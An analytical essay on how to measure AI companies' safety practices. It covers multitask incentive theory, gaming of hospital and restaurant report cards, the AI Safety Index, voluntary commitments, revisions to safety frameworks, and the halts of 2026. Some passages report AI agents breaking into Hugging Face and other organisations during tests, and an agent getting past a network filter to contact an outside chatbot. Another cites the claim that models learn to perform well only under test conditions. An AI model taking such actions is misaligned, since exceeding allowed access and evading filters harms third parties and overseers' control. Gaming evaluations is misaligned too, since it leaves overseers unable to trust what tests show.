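Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991) explains why rewarding one part of a job can be worse than offering no reward. In their model, an employer pays a worker who divides effort between several tasks. The employer can measure some tasks better than others, and effort on one task makes effort on the others harder for the worker. A larger reward for a measured task therefore leads the worker to put more effort into it and less into the rest. Holmström and Milgrom also assume that people do some work willingly, so the worker still puts effort into an unrewarded task until a reward for another task draws that effort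 away.

Suppose a security team has ten units of effort. Each unit spent on documentation adds one unit of protection and each unit spent on monitoring adds three, but the scorecard counts only documentation.

| | Documentation | Monitoring | Score | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the scorecard | 4 | 6 | 4 | 4 + 18 = 22 |
| Afterwards, same team | 8 | 2 | 8 | 8 + 6 = 14 |
| Afterwards, larger team | 8 | 4⅔ | 8 | 8 + 14 = 22 |
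| Team that cares only about the score | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 |

The score doubles while protection falls by more than a third. Before the scorecard, a score of 8 would have meant a team of twenty with 44 units of protection, so an evaluator who still used that relationship would think this company more than three times as safe as it is.

Holmström and Milgrom also derive the best size for the reward. When the employer can measure only one of two tasks, it is:

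reward = (b₁ − b₂k) / (1 + R)

b₁ is the value of a unit of the measured task, b₂ is the value of a unit of the unmeasured task, and k is the amount of unmeasured work lost for each extra unit of measured work. R is never negative, and it grows with the noise in the measure and the worker's dislike of risk. For the team of ten, b₁ is 1, b₂ is 3 and k is 1, so the top of the fraction is 1 − 3 = −2 and the ideal reward for documentation is negative. A non-profit that can't reasonably penalise companies for keeping records would therefore do better not to score documentation.

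The sign changes when k falls below one third. This could happen if a poor score leads the company to give its security team a larger budget, as the non-profit hopes. In the table's third row, the team has grown by 2⅔ units, k is exactly one third, and the company is as well protected as before. The non-profit should therefore find out whether companies increased their security budgets after a poor score or gave the same people different work. Unlike an employer, who sets the size of the reward, the publisher of a scorecard has little control over how much customers and journalists care about it.

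### Surgeons and restaurants

New York began publishing death rates for heart bypass surgery around 1990, and Pennsylvania followed in 1992. These report cards covered hospitals and individual surgeons, and adjusted for how ill the patients were. A surgeon could improve a rating by operating better or by turning away patients who were sicker than the adjustment allowed for.

David Dranove, Daniel Kessler and colleagues tested this in *Is More Information Better?* (2003). They used national records for 1987 to 1994 from Medicare, the US insurance programme for older people, to compare changes in the two states with changes elsewhere. Because surgeons choose their bypass patients, the researchers also looked at everyone who went to hospital with a heart attack. They measured how ill patients were by hospital spending in the year before admission, which a surgeon could not alter.

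Bypass patients in New York and Pennsylvania became about 4 to 5 per cent healthier by this measure, relative to those in other states. The share of heart attack patients who had a bypass rose by 0.6 to 0.9 percentage points, and the extra operations went mainly to healthier people. Sicker patients had worse outcomes and cost more to treat. The report cards improved the matching of patients to hospitals, but Dranove and colleagues conclude that the cards did net harm, at least in the short run.

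An earlier study by Eric Peterson and colleagues (1998) was more favourable. It found that deaths within 30 days of a bypass fell by 33 per cent among New York's Medicare patients between 1987 and 1992, compared with 19 per cent nationally. It also found no sign that surgeons were turning people away. Dranove and colleagues' design is better for detecting selection, because their data include patients who never had an operation. But their results cover only the first few years, and surgeons and the states' statisticians may have adapted since.

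Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grades for restaurants in 1998. Inspectors scored each kitchen out of 100, and restaurants showed the result in the window as an A for 90 or more, a B for 80 to 89 and a C for 70 to 79. *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (Ginger Zhe Jin and Phillip Leslie, 2003) compared Los Angeles with the rest of California and found that inspection scores rose, customers became more sensitive to hygiene, and hospital admissions for foodborne illness fell by 20 per cent. The study became a standard example of successful disclosure.

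Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined that result in *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (2019), using more hospital data and separate records of illnesses that doctors must report. Their analysis did not support the 20 per cent fall. California's largest salmonella outbreak had hit the south of the state before grading began, so admissions there were bound to fall afterwards. Other southern counties that had not changed their grading showed the same apparent benefit. The re-analysis removes the best evidence that grades prevented illness, though it doesn't prove that they are useless. The rise in inspection scores is weak evidence by itself, especially since Jin and Leslie's data show scores bunching just above 90, as they would if inspectors gave a few extra points to restaurants just short of an A.

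The surgeons' report cards counted deaths, which are much closer to what patients care about than a kitchen inspection is to what diners care about. Surgeons could still game the count by choosing which patients to operate on. Hospitals also reported how ill their own patients were, and the recorded share with chronic lung disease in New York more than doubled within a few years. A restaurant can't choose which parts of its kitchen an inspector looks at, and it usually doesn't know the day of the visit. Its easiest way to get a better grade is to benefit from the inspector's discretion when its score is near a cut-off. Publishing the exact score would make this less tempting, because the difference between 89 and 90 matters less to customers than the difference between a B and an A.

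### Ratings of AI companies

AI companies are more like the hospitals than the restaurants, because they supply most of the information used to rate them. The fourth edition of the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. The institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, collected public evidence up to 3 June and sent each company a survey, to which five replied. Seven outside experts then gave each company letter grades in the domains they knew about, with no fixed weights for the indicators. The institute averaged the grades within each domain, then across the six domains. Anthropic came first with 2.66 on a scale where a B is worth 3, and the French company Mistral came last with 0.33.

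The score is meant to work as a reward. The Future of Life Institute (2026) says in its summary of the edition that it wants to counter commercial incentives by "creating reputational pressure". Its website presents recommendations to each company as ways to improve future scores "with relatively modest effort". Some would take a great deal of effort, such as giving an independent body the power to halt a release. But the advice to several low-scoring companies starts with publishing a safety framework, and for three of them it includes publicising a whistleblower policy.

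About 14 of the 37 indicators depend mainly on what a company has published, signed or told the institute. They include all four indicators on safety frameworks, and others that cover whether a company has published a specification of how a model should behave, signed the EU's code of practice, or answered the institute's survey. Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so Mistral could double its overall score by raising its grade for information sharing from D− to the B− that OpenAI and Google DeepMind received. It could make most of that improvement by publishing, signing and speaking in public, without changing any safeguards.

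A company's whistleblowing policy can differ greatly from its conduct. The institute scores the quality of each company's policy from 0 to 10 on each of 29 points, and gives 0 where it has no information. Anthropic averages 5.7 and the Chinese company DeepSeek averages 0.0. If DeepSeek published an equivalent policy, it would score about 5.7, whether or not any employee dared to use it. Meta scores 10 for protecting staff who report breaches of safety commitments, but the reviewers criticised it for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement.

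That criticism comes from a separate indicator, which covers how companies have treated people who raised concerns. The score on it is harder to raise with a document, but the indicator has its own weakness. The institute counts a lack of public leaks as good practice, reasoning that a healthy company deals with problems internally, but a company whose employees are too frightened to talk would also have few leaks.

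Reviewers can partly resist gaming by ignoring signals that take little effort to produce. One dismissed the commitments signed by companies without a framework as "generic", and a company cannot easily target weightings that differ between reviewers. But outsiders can't reproduce the grades, and a company that wants to improve can't tell which change would count most. The reviewers' discretion also doesn't protect against false information. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it cannot verify individual claims and has to assume that official reports are true. It does not assess spending on the protection of model weights because companies rarely disclose it, so this problem would be worse for the invented scorecard.

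There is little evidence that companies have changed their practices because of the Index. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth after publishing a more detailed safety framework, but the institute links the recent wave of frameworks to approaching legal deadlines in the US and the EU. The clearest direct effect is that companies answer the Index's survey, which they would not do without the Index, though even there the pressure is limited. Elon Musk's xAI did not reply for the first time since the first edition, and Mistral, which makes models that anyone can download and modify, told AFP that the framework does not suit its approach, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

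The institute could test its influence with material it already has. For each company, it could list the changes it recommended and a similar number of equally easy changes that it considered but did not recommend. If companies made 12 of 40 recommended changes within a year and 4 of the 40 others, the Index plausibly caused some of the difference. Separating changes to documents from changes in conduct in both lists would show which kind of change the pressure produces.

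Some indicators depend on events that companies do not control. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reported that grades for current harms dropped considerably in the winter 2025 edition, in large part because of incidents involving ChatGPT. Publishing a policy would not have prevented that drop. But a company with hundreds of millions of users will have more reported incidents than a small one with equally safe products, so incident counts need to be adjusted for usage, and companies would have to supply the usage figures.

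### Is measurement in AI oversight inherently unstable?

Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco are more pessimistic in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (*Issues in Science and Technology*, 2026). They argue that the tests used to oversee AI belong to the same competitive system as the products they test. Volkswagen's engineers had to write software that recognised an emissions test and changed how the car ran. AI developers can do something similar deliberately, they say, but a model can also learn to perform well under test conditions without anyone intending it. Better tests help for a while and then become less reliable too, so they call measurement "inherently unstable".

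Gasser and colleagues propose overseeing the measures as well as the models. Regulators would use several measures that constrain each other instead of one combined score, and would regularly ask who is being harmed and what would count as failure. Each evaluation framework would expire unless an independent review found that it still tracked what it was meant to track. Warning signs would include a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, shrinking differences between the best systems, and test results that improve while real-world outcomes do not. When a measure fails, the overseers would study why instead of only replacing it.

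The multitask model supports using several measures, provided they cover the different kinds of work. If the scorecard counted a unit of monitoring the same as a unit of documentation, the team would score 10 however it divided its effort, and would have no reason to abandon the more useful work. Five measures of documentation would not change the team's incentive. Gasser and colleagues object to combined scores, but separate grades are harder to publicize, because a ranking with a winner and a loser gets into the newspapers more easily than six separate grades.

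The claim that decay is inevitable is harder to accept. Test results shape a model only if developers train on the test or something like it, or use the results to choose between versions. If an outside body keeps the test private and seldom uses it, developers have much less opportunity to do either. The test may decay eventually, but an evaluator choosing a measure for the next two years needs to know whether it will last that long.

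Decay is also difficult to spot. The ten companies' scores would bunch together near the top whether all ten had secured their weights or all ten had learned to game the scorecard. Only outcomes could show which had happened. Regulators can get outcomes for a credit-scoring system by checking who repaid their loans, but a review of measures of catastrophic risk would have to rely on intermediate checks, such as the hired testers.

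### Defences and their costs

*Unannounced checks* make the measurement harder to prepare for. Suppose the non-profit picks three of its ten companies at random each year and sends testers to see whether the companies' controls match their answers. A company that exaggerates then has a 30 per cent chance of exposure each year. If exaggerating brings in $1 million of extra sales a year, exposure has to cost the company more than about $3.3 million to deter exaggeration. Random re-checks were part of a reform that made factory auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat report pollution more truthfully.

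The main obstacle is access. A restaurant has to admit the inspector, but an AI company can refuse a non-profit, and it has a legitimate reason to limit how many outsiders can get access to its weights. Companies could agree in advance to a visit on an unspecified day, though those with the most to hide would be the least likely to agree. A legal right of entry would solve this, but it would require passing a law first.

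*Rotating indicators* make the measure harder to target. The non-profit could toss a coin after the year ends to decide whether to score documentation or monitoring. The team's expected score would be 5 however it split its ten units, so it would gain nothing by neglecting monitoring. This gives the same protection as scoring both tasks every year, but the non-profit only has to measure one.

Rotating indicators makes scores depend partly on luck and makes it hard to compare years. The Future of Life Institute keeps its indicators largely stable so that it can track companies over time, and 35 of the 37 in the latest edition come from the previous one. A reasonable compromise is to keep a fixed core and rotate the rest. If a company improves by 20 points on the core but only 2 on indicators it could not have predicted, most of its gain on the core is probably specific to the test.

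*Measures not tied to rewards* can expose the same pattern. In the 1990s, Texas schools faced consequences for their pupils' results on a state test, but not for results on a national test taken by a sample of pupils. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein et al., 2000) found that gains on the state test were several times larger. The two tests did not cover identical material, which may explain some of the gap, but pupils probably learned less than the state results suggested.

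A measure without rewards puts no pressure on anyone, so it can check the public scorecard but can't replace it. Companies also have less reason to cooperate with a test that can't improve their reputation. The non-profit might survey former security staff instead. That needs no permission from the companies, but it would reach people with grievances more easily than people without them.

Such a measure is also hard to keep free of rewards, because the non-profit has incentives too. If its donors renew their grants when average scores rise, its staff will be tempted to choose indicators that companies find easy to improve. Donors could reduce this temptation by paying someone else to run the private measure and judging the non-profit on whether its own scores agree with that measure, even in a year when both fall.

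## Written commitments and actual conduct

Suppose the non-profit gives up on scoring and asks the ten companies for a promise instead: each will limit how many employees can copy its model weights. All ten sign. The non-profit can now report complete success, but people commonly count four different things as the success of a commitment:

- A company makes it.
- It is specific enough that someone could establish that the company had broken it.
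- The company keeps it.
- Keeping it lowers the risk.

Say that six of the ten companies set a maximum number of employees with access, while the other four promise "appropriate" limits. A year later, an auditor finds that four of the six are within their limits. Three of these already were when they signed, and the fourth has cut access from 400 employees to 50. The campaign's success rate is then 100 per cent if the non-profit counts companies that signed, 60 per cent if it counts those that set a number, 40 per cent if it counts those within their limit, and 10 per cent if it counts those that cut access to get there. Even 10 per cent could be too high if a thief only needs to bribe one of the remaining 50 employees, or too low, because a company with a vague promise may have restricted access too.

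The share of commitments that companies keep can also mislead. A company that keeps seven of ten precise promises will look less reliable than one that makes ten vague promises and can claim to have kept them all, even though the first may have done far more.

Laws that make developers disclose what data they train on have similar problems. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) find gaps between the laws' goals and the disclosures they require, between the requirements and their enforcement, and between disclosure and any change in what developers do. Because of the last gap, such a law can fail even if every company obeys it.

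### The White House commitments

In July 2023 seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, including testing models before release, protecting model weights and reporting what models can and cannot do. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, broke the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and scored all 16 companies. The mean score was 53 per cent. OpenAI came first with 83 per cent and Apple last with 13 per cent.

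A company got a point only if the researchers found a document, published by the company itself by the end of 2024, that demonstrated the practice. Leaks, press reports and outside analyses did not count. Only one of the eight commitments was a promise to report publicly, so a company could have kept the other seven and still scored zero on them. A zero may mean that the company broke its promise, or only that the researchers found no published evidence of the practice.

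This matters most for the security of model weights, where the average was 17 per cent and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero. Companies have a good reason to keep details of their defences from thieves. But OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft each documented two of the three practices the researchers looked for, so the others could probably have disclosed something without helping an attacker.

The 17 per cent average also depends on one company's score. Wang and colleagues list Palantir among the companies that score zero in their text but give it full marks in their tables. The average is 17 per cent if Palantir scores zero, but if it gets full marks, the average rises to 23 per cent, the figure in their results section, and only ten companies score zero.

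Commitments that did not apply to a company affected the scores too. The highest average, 92 per cent, was for marking AI-generated audio and images so that people can tell where they came from. But only eight of the companies made models that generate audio or images, and the others got full scores because the commitment did not apply to them. Without this commitment, the mean over the remaining 26 indicators falls to about 47 per cent. Some signatories hardly develop models and so have few weights to protect, but they got no such credit for weight security.

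Many of the commitments were too vague to break. Two researchers independently scored every company and agreed on 76 per cent of the 480 decisions. Wang and colleagues blame much of the disagreement on ambiguous wording. For example, Meta got the point for the commitment to protect children because it works with two child-protection organisations. The researchers gave credit for constructive steps even when a company's other conduct contradicted them, so Meta would have got the point whatever else it did.

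The study does not show what the companies would have done without the commitments. All 16 reported their models' capabilities, but they also do this to advertise them. The seven companies that signed first averaged 69 per cent, compared with 45 per cent for the eight that signed in September, but Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's practices were already closer to the commitments. An evaluator could learn more by applying the same indicators to documents from June 2023, before anyone had signed, and to similar companies that never signed. If signatories had improved by 20 points and the others by 15, the commitments might explain the 5-point difference. Even this could overstate their effect, because a company that already plans to improve has less reason to refuse to sign.

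### What safety frameworks commit companies to

Twelve AI companies published safety frameworks after the Seoul summit of May 2024. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored these frameworks on 65 criteria derived from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score was 18 per cent. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent and Cohere lowest with 8 per cent.

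These low scores partly reflect a demanding standard, since the other industries have had decades to develop their practices. To see what AI companies could do now, Stelling and colleagues took the best score any company achieved on each criterion. A company that adopted all these best practices would score 54 per cent, three times the median.

That 54 per cent combines promises from companies in different positions. For 16 of the 65 criteria, the highest score went to a company outside the five that Stelling and colleagues regard as leading in capability. G42, an Emirati company, scores 90 per cent for promising annual external audits. A company years away from building a dangerous model can easily promise an audit or a pause, because it may never have to act on what the audit finds. The same promises could constrain a leading developer much more. Stelling and colleagues disclose that they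 work at SaferAI, which helped G42 write its framework.

Many of the promises in the frameworks are so loose that they would be hard to break. Most frameworks use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" about pausing, and leave the final decision to the company's executives. All twelve companies score below 25 per cent for defining, in terms an outsider could check, how much risk they would accept.

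Stelling and colleagues scored only the text of the frameworks. They warn that this could underrate a company that does more than it writes down and overrate one that does less. For example, xAI committed in its framework to share evaluation results, then released Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers usually report them. The choice of evidence also affects the ranking. Stelling and colleagues gave Meta 21 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent, whereas AI Lab Watch, a website that considers a wider range of safety practices, gave Meta 5 per cent and Google DeepMind 20 per cent.

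The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by an international group of experts, calls the effectiveness of these frameworks "uncertain". Most frameworks are recent, companies publish little about how they apply them, and no standardised external audits exist. The report also identifies a gap in the evidence on how fully companies meet their voluntary commitments. Researchers therefore know a good deal about what the frameworks contain, much less about whether companies follow them, and almost nothing about how much doing so reduces risk.

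### Rewriting a commitment

A company can avoid breaking a written commitment by changing the text. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive framework versions from seven developers. A change counted as material if it altered, for example, what a commitment covered, who had to act, how firm the obligation was, or what would happen after a bad test result.

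Of the 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230 (75 per cent) weakened a commitment, removed it, or moved it out of the framework's binding text. Google DeepMind's threshold for models that speed up AI research, for instance, had been "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version referred only to "historical rates", while the announcement described the company's capability levels as "sharpened". An outsider could have checked whether research was going twice as fast as in 2020 to 2024, but would find it much harder to establish that a company had crossed the new threshold.

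The 75 per cent figure leaves out 173 commitments that developers added. Including them lowers the share of changes that weakened the frameworks to 48 per cent. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the frameworks became weaker overall, because one deleted promise to halt training could matter more than a dozen new promises to write reports. Some of the weaker wording may also correct an earlier mistake, such as a threshold that nobody could measure.

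Zhu then checked whether readers could have learned of each change from the developer's own account of the revision. Eight of the twelve pairs had such an account, and they contained 392 material changes, including additions:

| What the developer's account contained | Changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The change and its direction | 140 | 36% |
| Only a partial description, such as the type of commitment affected | 134 | 34% |
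| Nothing about the change | 118 | 30% |

Zhu found that 64 per cent of the changes were silent under his strict standard, meaning that the account did not fully identify them. Under his lenient standard, which accepts a partial description, 30 per cent were silent. Under the strict standard, 70 per cent of weakenings were silent, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide the weakenings. The people who write these accounts may simply be more interested in what they have added.

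The coding is the main limitation. Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, did the first pass and all the reliability checks. Zhu was the only person who coded the changes, and he also wrote the rules and settled disputes. Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments and agreed closely with him about which had changed and how. They agreed much less about how fully developers had announced the changes, scoring about 0.6 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually require at least 0.667 for even tentative conclusions.

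Most of these disagreements were about whether an announcement was full or partial, so the lenient figure of 30 per cent is more reliable than the strict figure of 64 per cent. But models from one family may make the same mistakes, and the revisions these models coded include Anthropic's. Two people who did not know Zhu's hypothesis could recode 100 of the changes in a few days, which would be a much better check.

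### What the law requires

The EU and California now regulate these revisions. According to Zhu, developers that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must review their frameworks at least once a year. They must explain how and why the framework changed in a changelog attached to every update, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. California's law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days of any material change.

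Neither requires a list of every commitment that changed. A developer could arguably comply by explaining that it had made its safeguard requirements less prescriptive, which would leave readers to find the weakened commitments themselves. Zhu therefore proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A marked-up copy would let readers find every change, but they could not always tell which ones matter. Among revisions with an account, 60 per cent of changes were silent by the strict standard in the three that developers finished before California's law took effect, compared with 67 per cent in the five since. Eight revisions are far too few to judge the law's effect.

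California can also fine a developer up to $1 million for violating the developer's own framework, although Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine gives companies a reason to keep their commitments, but also to write commitments they cannot break. An evaluator who found fewer violations after 2026 would need to check whether the commitments had become vaguer.

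People also look for signs of compliance in what developers write about the law. For *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026), Mojica-Hanke, Aigbovbiosa-Igbinovia and Herbold searched Hugging Face, the largest website for sharing AI models and datasets, for references to the EU's AI Act. In September 2026, they collected over 4.2 million repository cards, the pages on which people describe their uploads. Only 1,394 of the cards (0.033 per cent) mentioned the Act in a relevant way.

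The 99.967 per cent of repositories that do not mention the Act are not necessarily breaking the law. Many hold datasets, small experiments or copies of other people's models, and the Act may require little or nothing of their owners. An owner could also publish the required summary of training data without naming the Act. Mentioning the Act does not demonstrate compliance either. About 81 per cent of the relevant cards contained statements about compliance or responsibility, but these were mostly about who was responsible, with little on how anyone had complied.

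Counting complaints has similar problems. The researchers found 15 discussions in which users alleged a violation, but one user had started ten of them, and others had reported that user for spam in three. Mojica-Hanke and colleagues acknowledge that few mentions of the Act do not imply non-compliance. Their count is evidence of how people on the site talk about the Act, and repeating it in a year could show whether they talk about it more. To measure compliance, a researcher would do better to pick 200 models that the Act clearly covers and check whether each has the required documents.

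### Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in 2023, set out AI Safety Levels that required stronger protections for models with more dangerous capabilities. Anthropic described it as a "first-of-its-kind public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. If the safeguards were not ready, the company was supposed to pause.

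Other companies followed, encouraged by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models and helped popularise such policies. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) counted four companies with frameworks by September 2024, and 13 more that had promised one at Seoul. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) reported in an *International AI Safety Report* update that the number of companies with frameworks had more than doubled in 2025, to at least 12.

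For anyone who had worked to spread such policies, this growth was a success only in the first sense, that companies had made commitments. Anthropic, METR and the governments behind the Seoul summit could also each claim credit for the later frameworks, just as several funders could claim credit for Apollo Research.

In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which removed the commitment to pause unilaterally. Semafor and the newsletter Transformer reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that one developer's pause may not make the world safer if less careful developers carry on. The earlier commitment was also weaker than it looked, because version 2.2 allowed Anthropic to lower its required safeguards if competitors lacked equivalent ones, on the grounds that its own contribution to the risk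 would then be small.

Critics worry that such clauses let standards fall at every company. Stelling and colleagues note that Google DeepMind and Meta also measure some risks relative to what other models make possible. If every company does this, one company that lowers its standards gives the rest a reason to lower theirs. A company that promises to pause only when it has a comfortable lead is also bound only when pausing would set it back least, and not in a close race, when the original promise would have mattered most.

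The disagreement depends largely on what Anthropic would have done under the old text. If it would never have paused while competitors continued, the old policy misled anyone who relied on it, and the new one is at least more accurate. But if the promise made a pause even slightly more likely, or made governments more willing to require everyone to pause, then removing it gave up that benefit. Anthropic is not publicly known to have faced a choice between keeping this promise and falling behind, so the old policy's record cannot show what it would have done.

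Anthropic explained at length its change to the commitment on pausing, and Stelling and colleagues contrast this openness with revisions that xAI and Google DeepMind made without clear justification. But Zhu counted 86 material changes in the same revision, of which 58 were silent by his strict standard and 27 by his lenient one. For example, Anthropic dropped a commitment to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards, and moved its commitments on security audits to another document, without identifying either change in its account of the revision. Anthropic has published marked-up copies for five of its seven revisions, but not for this one, which was the largest.

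An evaluator who counted Anthropic's 2023 policy as a success should have allowed for the chance that the company would withdraw its main promise. Suppose a company has a one-in-five chance of dropping a voluntary commitment each year. The commitment then has only a 51 per cent chance of lasting three years (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8), and its expected benefit over a decade is less than half that of a permanent commitment.

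The policy may still have had lasting effects through other people. The EU and California now require developers to have frameworks, and those requirements might have been harder to enact if no company had already written a framework. If so, the policy could have reduced risk more through these laws than through Anthropic's own commitments.

### The halts of 2026

In the summer of 2026, developers did stop some of their work. Reuters reported in August that OpenAI could not rule out that its then-unreleased model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyber capabilities in its safety framework. OpenAI suspended internal work on Astra that did not meet its strengthened security controls. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI says it paused some of its reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks and put its largest planned run of this kind on hold until 28 August.

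OpenAI's framework could explain the suspension. As the *International AI Safety Report 2026* summarises it, a model at the Critical level requires OpenAI to halt further development until its safeguards and security meet a matching standard. But an incident could explain it just as well. In mid-July OpenAI's own AI agents had broken into Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, and OpenAI had traced the attack to them on 20 July, less than three weeks before the suspension. The company may also have been responding to outside pressure. These explanations lead to different expectations:

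| Explanation | What we would expect | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| The framework | Halts when a model may have crossed a threshold, even without an incident | OpenAI suspended work when it could not rule out the Critical level, but this followed the attack |
| An incident | Halts soon after an incident, even if no written promise requires them | Anthropic halted some work after its models had breached outside organisations |
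| Outside pressure | Halts after bad publicity or official inquiries | Hugging Face had disclosed the attack in July, but a Senate inquiry began only in September |

Anthropic's halt shows that a company can pause without a standing promise to do so. Six months before the halt, the company had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. At the end of July, it disclosed that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. A month later, it said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

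OpenAI's conduct in September also fits the incident explanation better. On 1 September it classified Astra as Critical, and two days later it began releasing the model to selected customers, with restrictions on its cyber abilities. On 20 September an agent in a training run got past a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot. Within days, OpenAI paused other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites, but in both accounts the pause followed an incident.

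The September release is still compatible with the framework if OpenAI's safeguards had met the Critical standard by then, but outsiders cannot easily check whether they had. Axios also reported in August that OpenAI would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face attack, so events may be shaping the company's written commitments rather than the reverse.

The best evidence that frameworks affect conduct comes from less prominent decisions in 2025. Bengio and colleagues describe how Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each strengthened the safeguards on new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help someone make biological weapons. Frameworks typically prescribe this response, and no publicised attack had forced the companies to act. However, the evidence comes from the companies' own reports, and some companies might have taken the same precautions without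 a framework.

OpenAI's framework probably had little counterfactual effect in August 2026. If OpenAI would have had an 80 per cent chance of suspending the same work without the framework after an attack as serious as the one on Hugging Face, the framework could have raised that chance by at most 20 percentage points. It might have had more effect on how the company stopped, for example by giving staff an agreed procedure and a standard to meet before they resumed.

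These halts are also weak evidence about whether a company would keep a more demanding promise. The August pauses lasted weeks, and the companies decided for themselves when to resume. A company that stops for two weeks after an embarrassing attack might still refuse to stop for a year when a model crosses a threshold in a test, especially if its competitors continue.

OpenAI could resolve some of this uncertainty by publishing dated records of its decision. Under its framework, a Safety Advisory Group reviews reports on each model's capabilities and recommends next steps. The framework would deserve much of the credit if the group had recommended suspending work on Astra before anyone knew about the Hugging Face attack, but very little if staff cited it only after executives had decided to stop.

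## Responses that cancel or reverse the benefit

An *offsetting effect* is a response that cancels or reverses part of an intervention's benefit. For example, if a company restricts access to its model weights, a thief may steal a similar model from a competitor instead, and the harm from theft may not fall. Unlike gaming, which makes a measure less accurate, an offsetting effect changes the outcome itself, so it can occur even when every published figure is right.

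Suppose an intervention would lower risk by B if nobody responded to it, and the responses raise risk by R. The net reduction in risk is B − R, and R/B is the share of the benefit that the responses cancel. If R/B is 0.4, the intervention lowers risk by only 60 per cent of B. If R/B is above 1, the intervention raises risk overall.

Five mechanisms are especially relevant to AI risk:

- *Substitution*: people continue the restricted activity by other means. A Chinese developer who can't buy Nvidia's best chips uses Huawei's.
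- *Relocation*: the activity moves to someone else. Holden Karnofsky, who helped found Open Philanthropy and works at Anthropic, gives an example in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. If three of ten similar AI companies made their weights impossible to steal, a state attacker would steal from one of the other seven.
- *Mobilised opponents*: a campaign provokes a stronger campaign against it. After US states began to propose AI safety laws, technology investors and executives committed over $100 million to Leading the Future, a political group that opposes candidates who favour strict rules. They might have done this anyway, since the industry had other reasons to lobby.
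- *False reassurance*: people relax too early. Karnofsky worries that a technique to stop models from scheming could convince people that the problem is closer to a solution than it is.
- *Acceleration*: safety work speeds up the development it was meant to make safe, for example by making models more useful to customers.

Relocation reduces the expected benefit of the weight-security scorecard, estimated earlier at $15 million a year. That estimate was based on thieves giving up after failing at one company. If 60 per cent of them steal an equally capable model elsewhere, the benefit falls to $6 million a year.

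### Export controls on AI chips

The US limits on chip sales to China are a good test case because several groups have estimated how much computing power China gets by each route. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the controls mainly target advanced AI, which needs enormous computing power, and chips only secondarily. The controls are meant to stop Nvidia from shipping chips to Chinese developers, so that those developers have less computing power and their models arrive later or are less capable. Supporters hope this will limit China's military use of AI and preserve an American lead.

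Reuters' *How China got access to Nvidia's AI chips despite rules to stop them* traces US export controls from October 2022. The US tightened them a year later to catch chips that Nvidia had designed to fall just below the limits. It has also loosened them, approving shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced chips to Chinese companies between December 2025 and May 2026, although an approved shipment may never arrive. Counting only the chips that the US has blocked therefore overstates the controls' effect.

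China's share of the world's computing power is a better figure, but it depends on routes that are hard to observe. In April 2026 ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* estimated China's supply in *H100-equivalents*, a unit based on how many calculations per second one Nvidia H100 chip can do:

| Route | Median estimate | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal purchases from abroad | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
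| Smuggling | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
| Renting from data centres abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |

The total is about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or 14 per cent of a world total of roughly 20 million. This unit understates the usefulness of some chips. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million of Nvidia's H20 chips, which count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents, although ChinaTalk considers the H20 arguably better than the H100 for running finished models.

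Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The researchers combined two methods. They added up publicly alleged cases, which came to almost 300,000, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling, which gave a median of 530,000. They also multiplied the number of Chinese vendors by the likely sales of each, which gave a median of 700,000.

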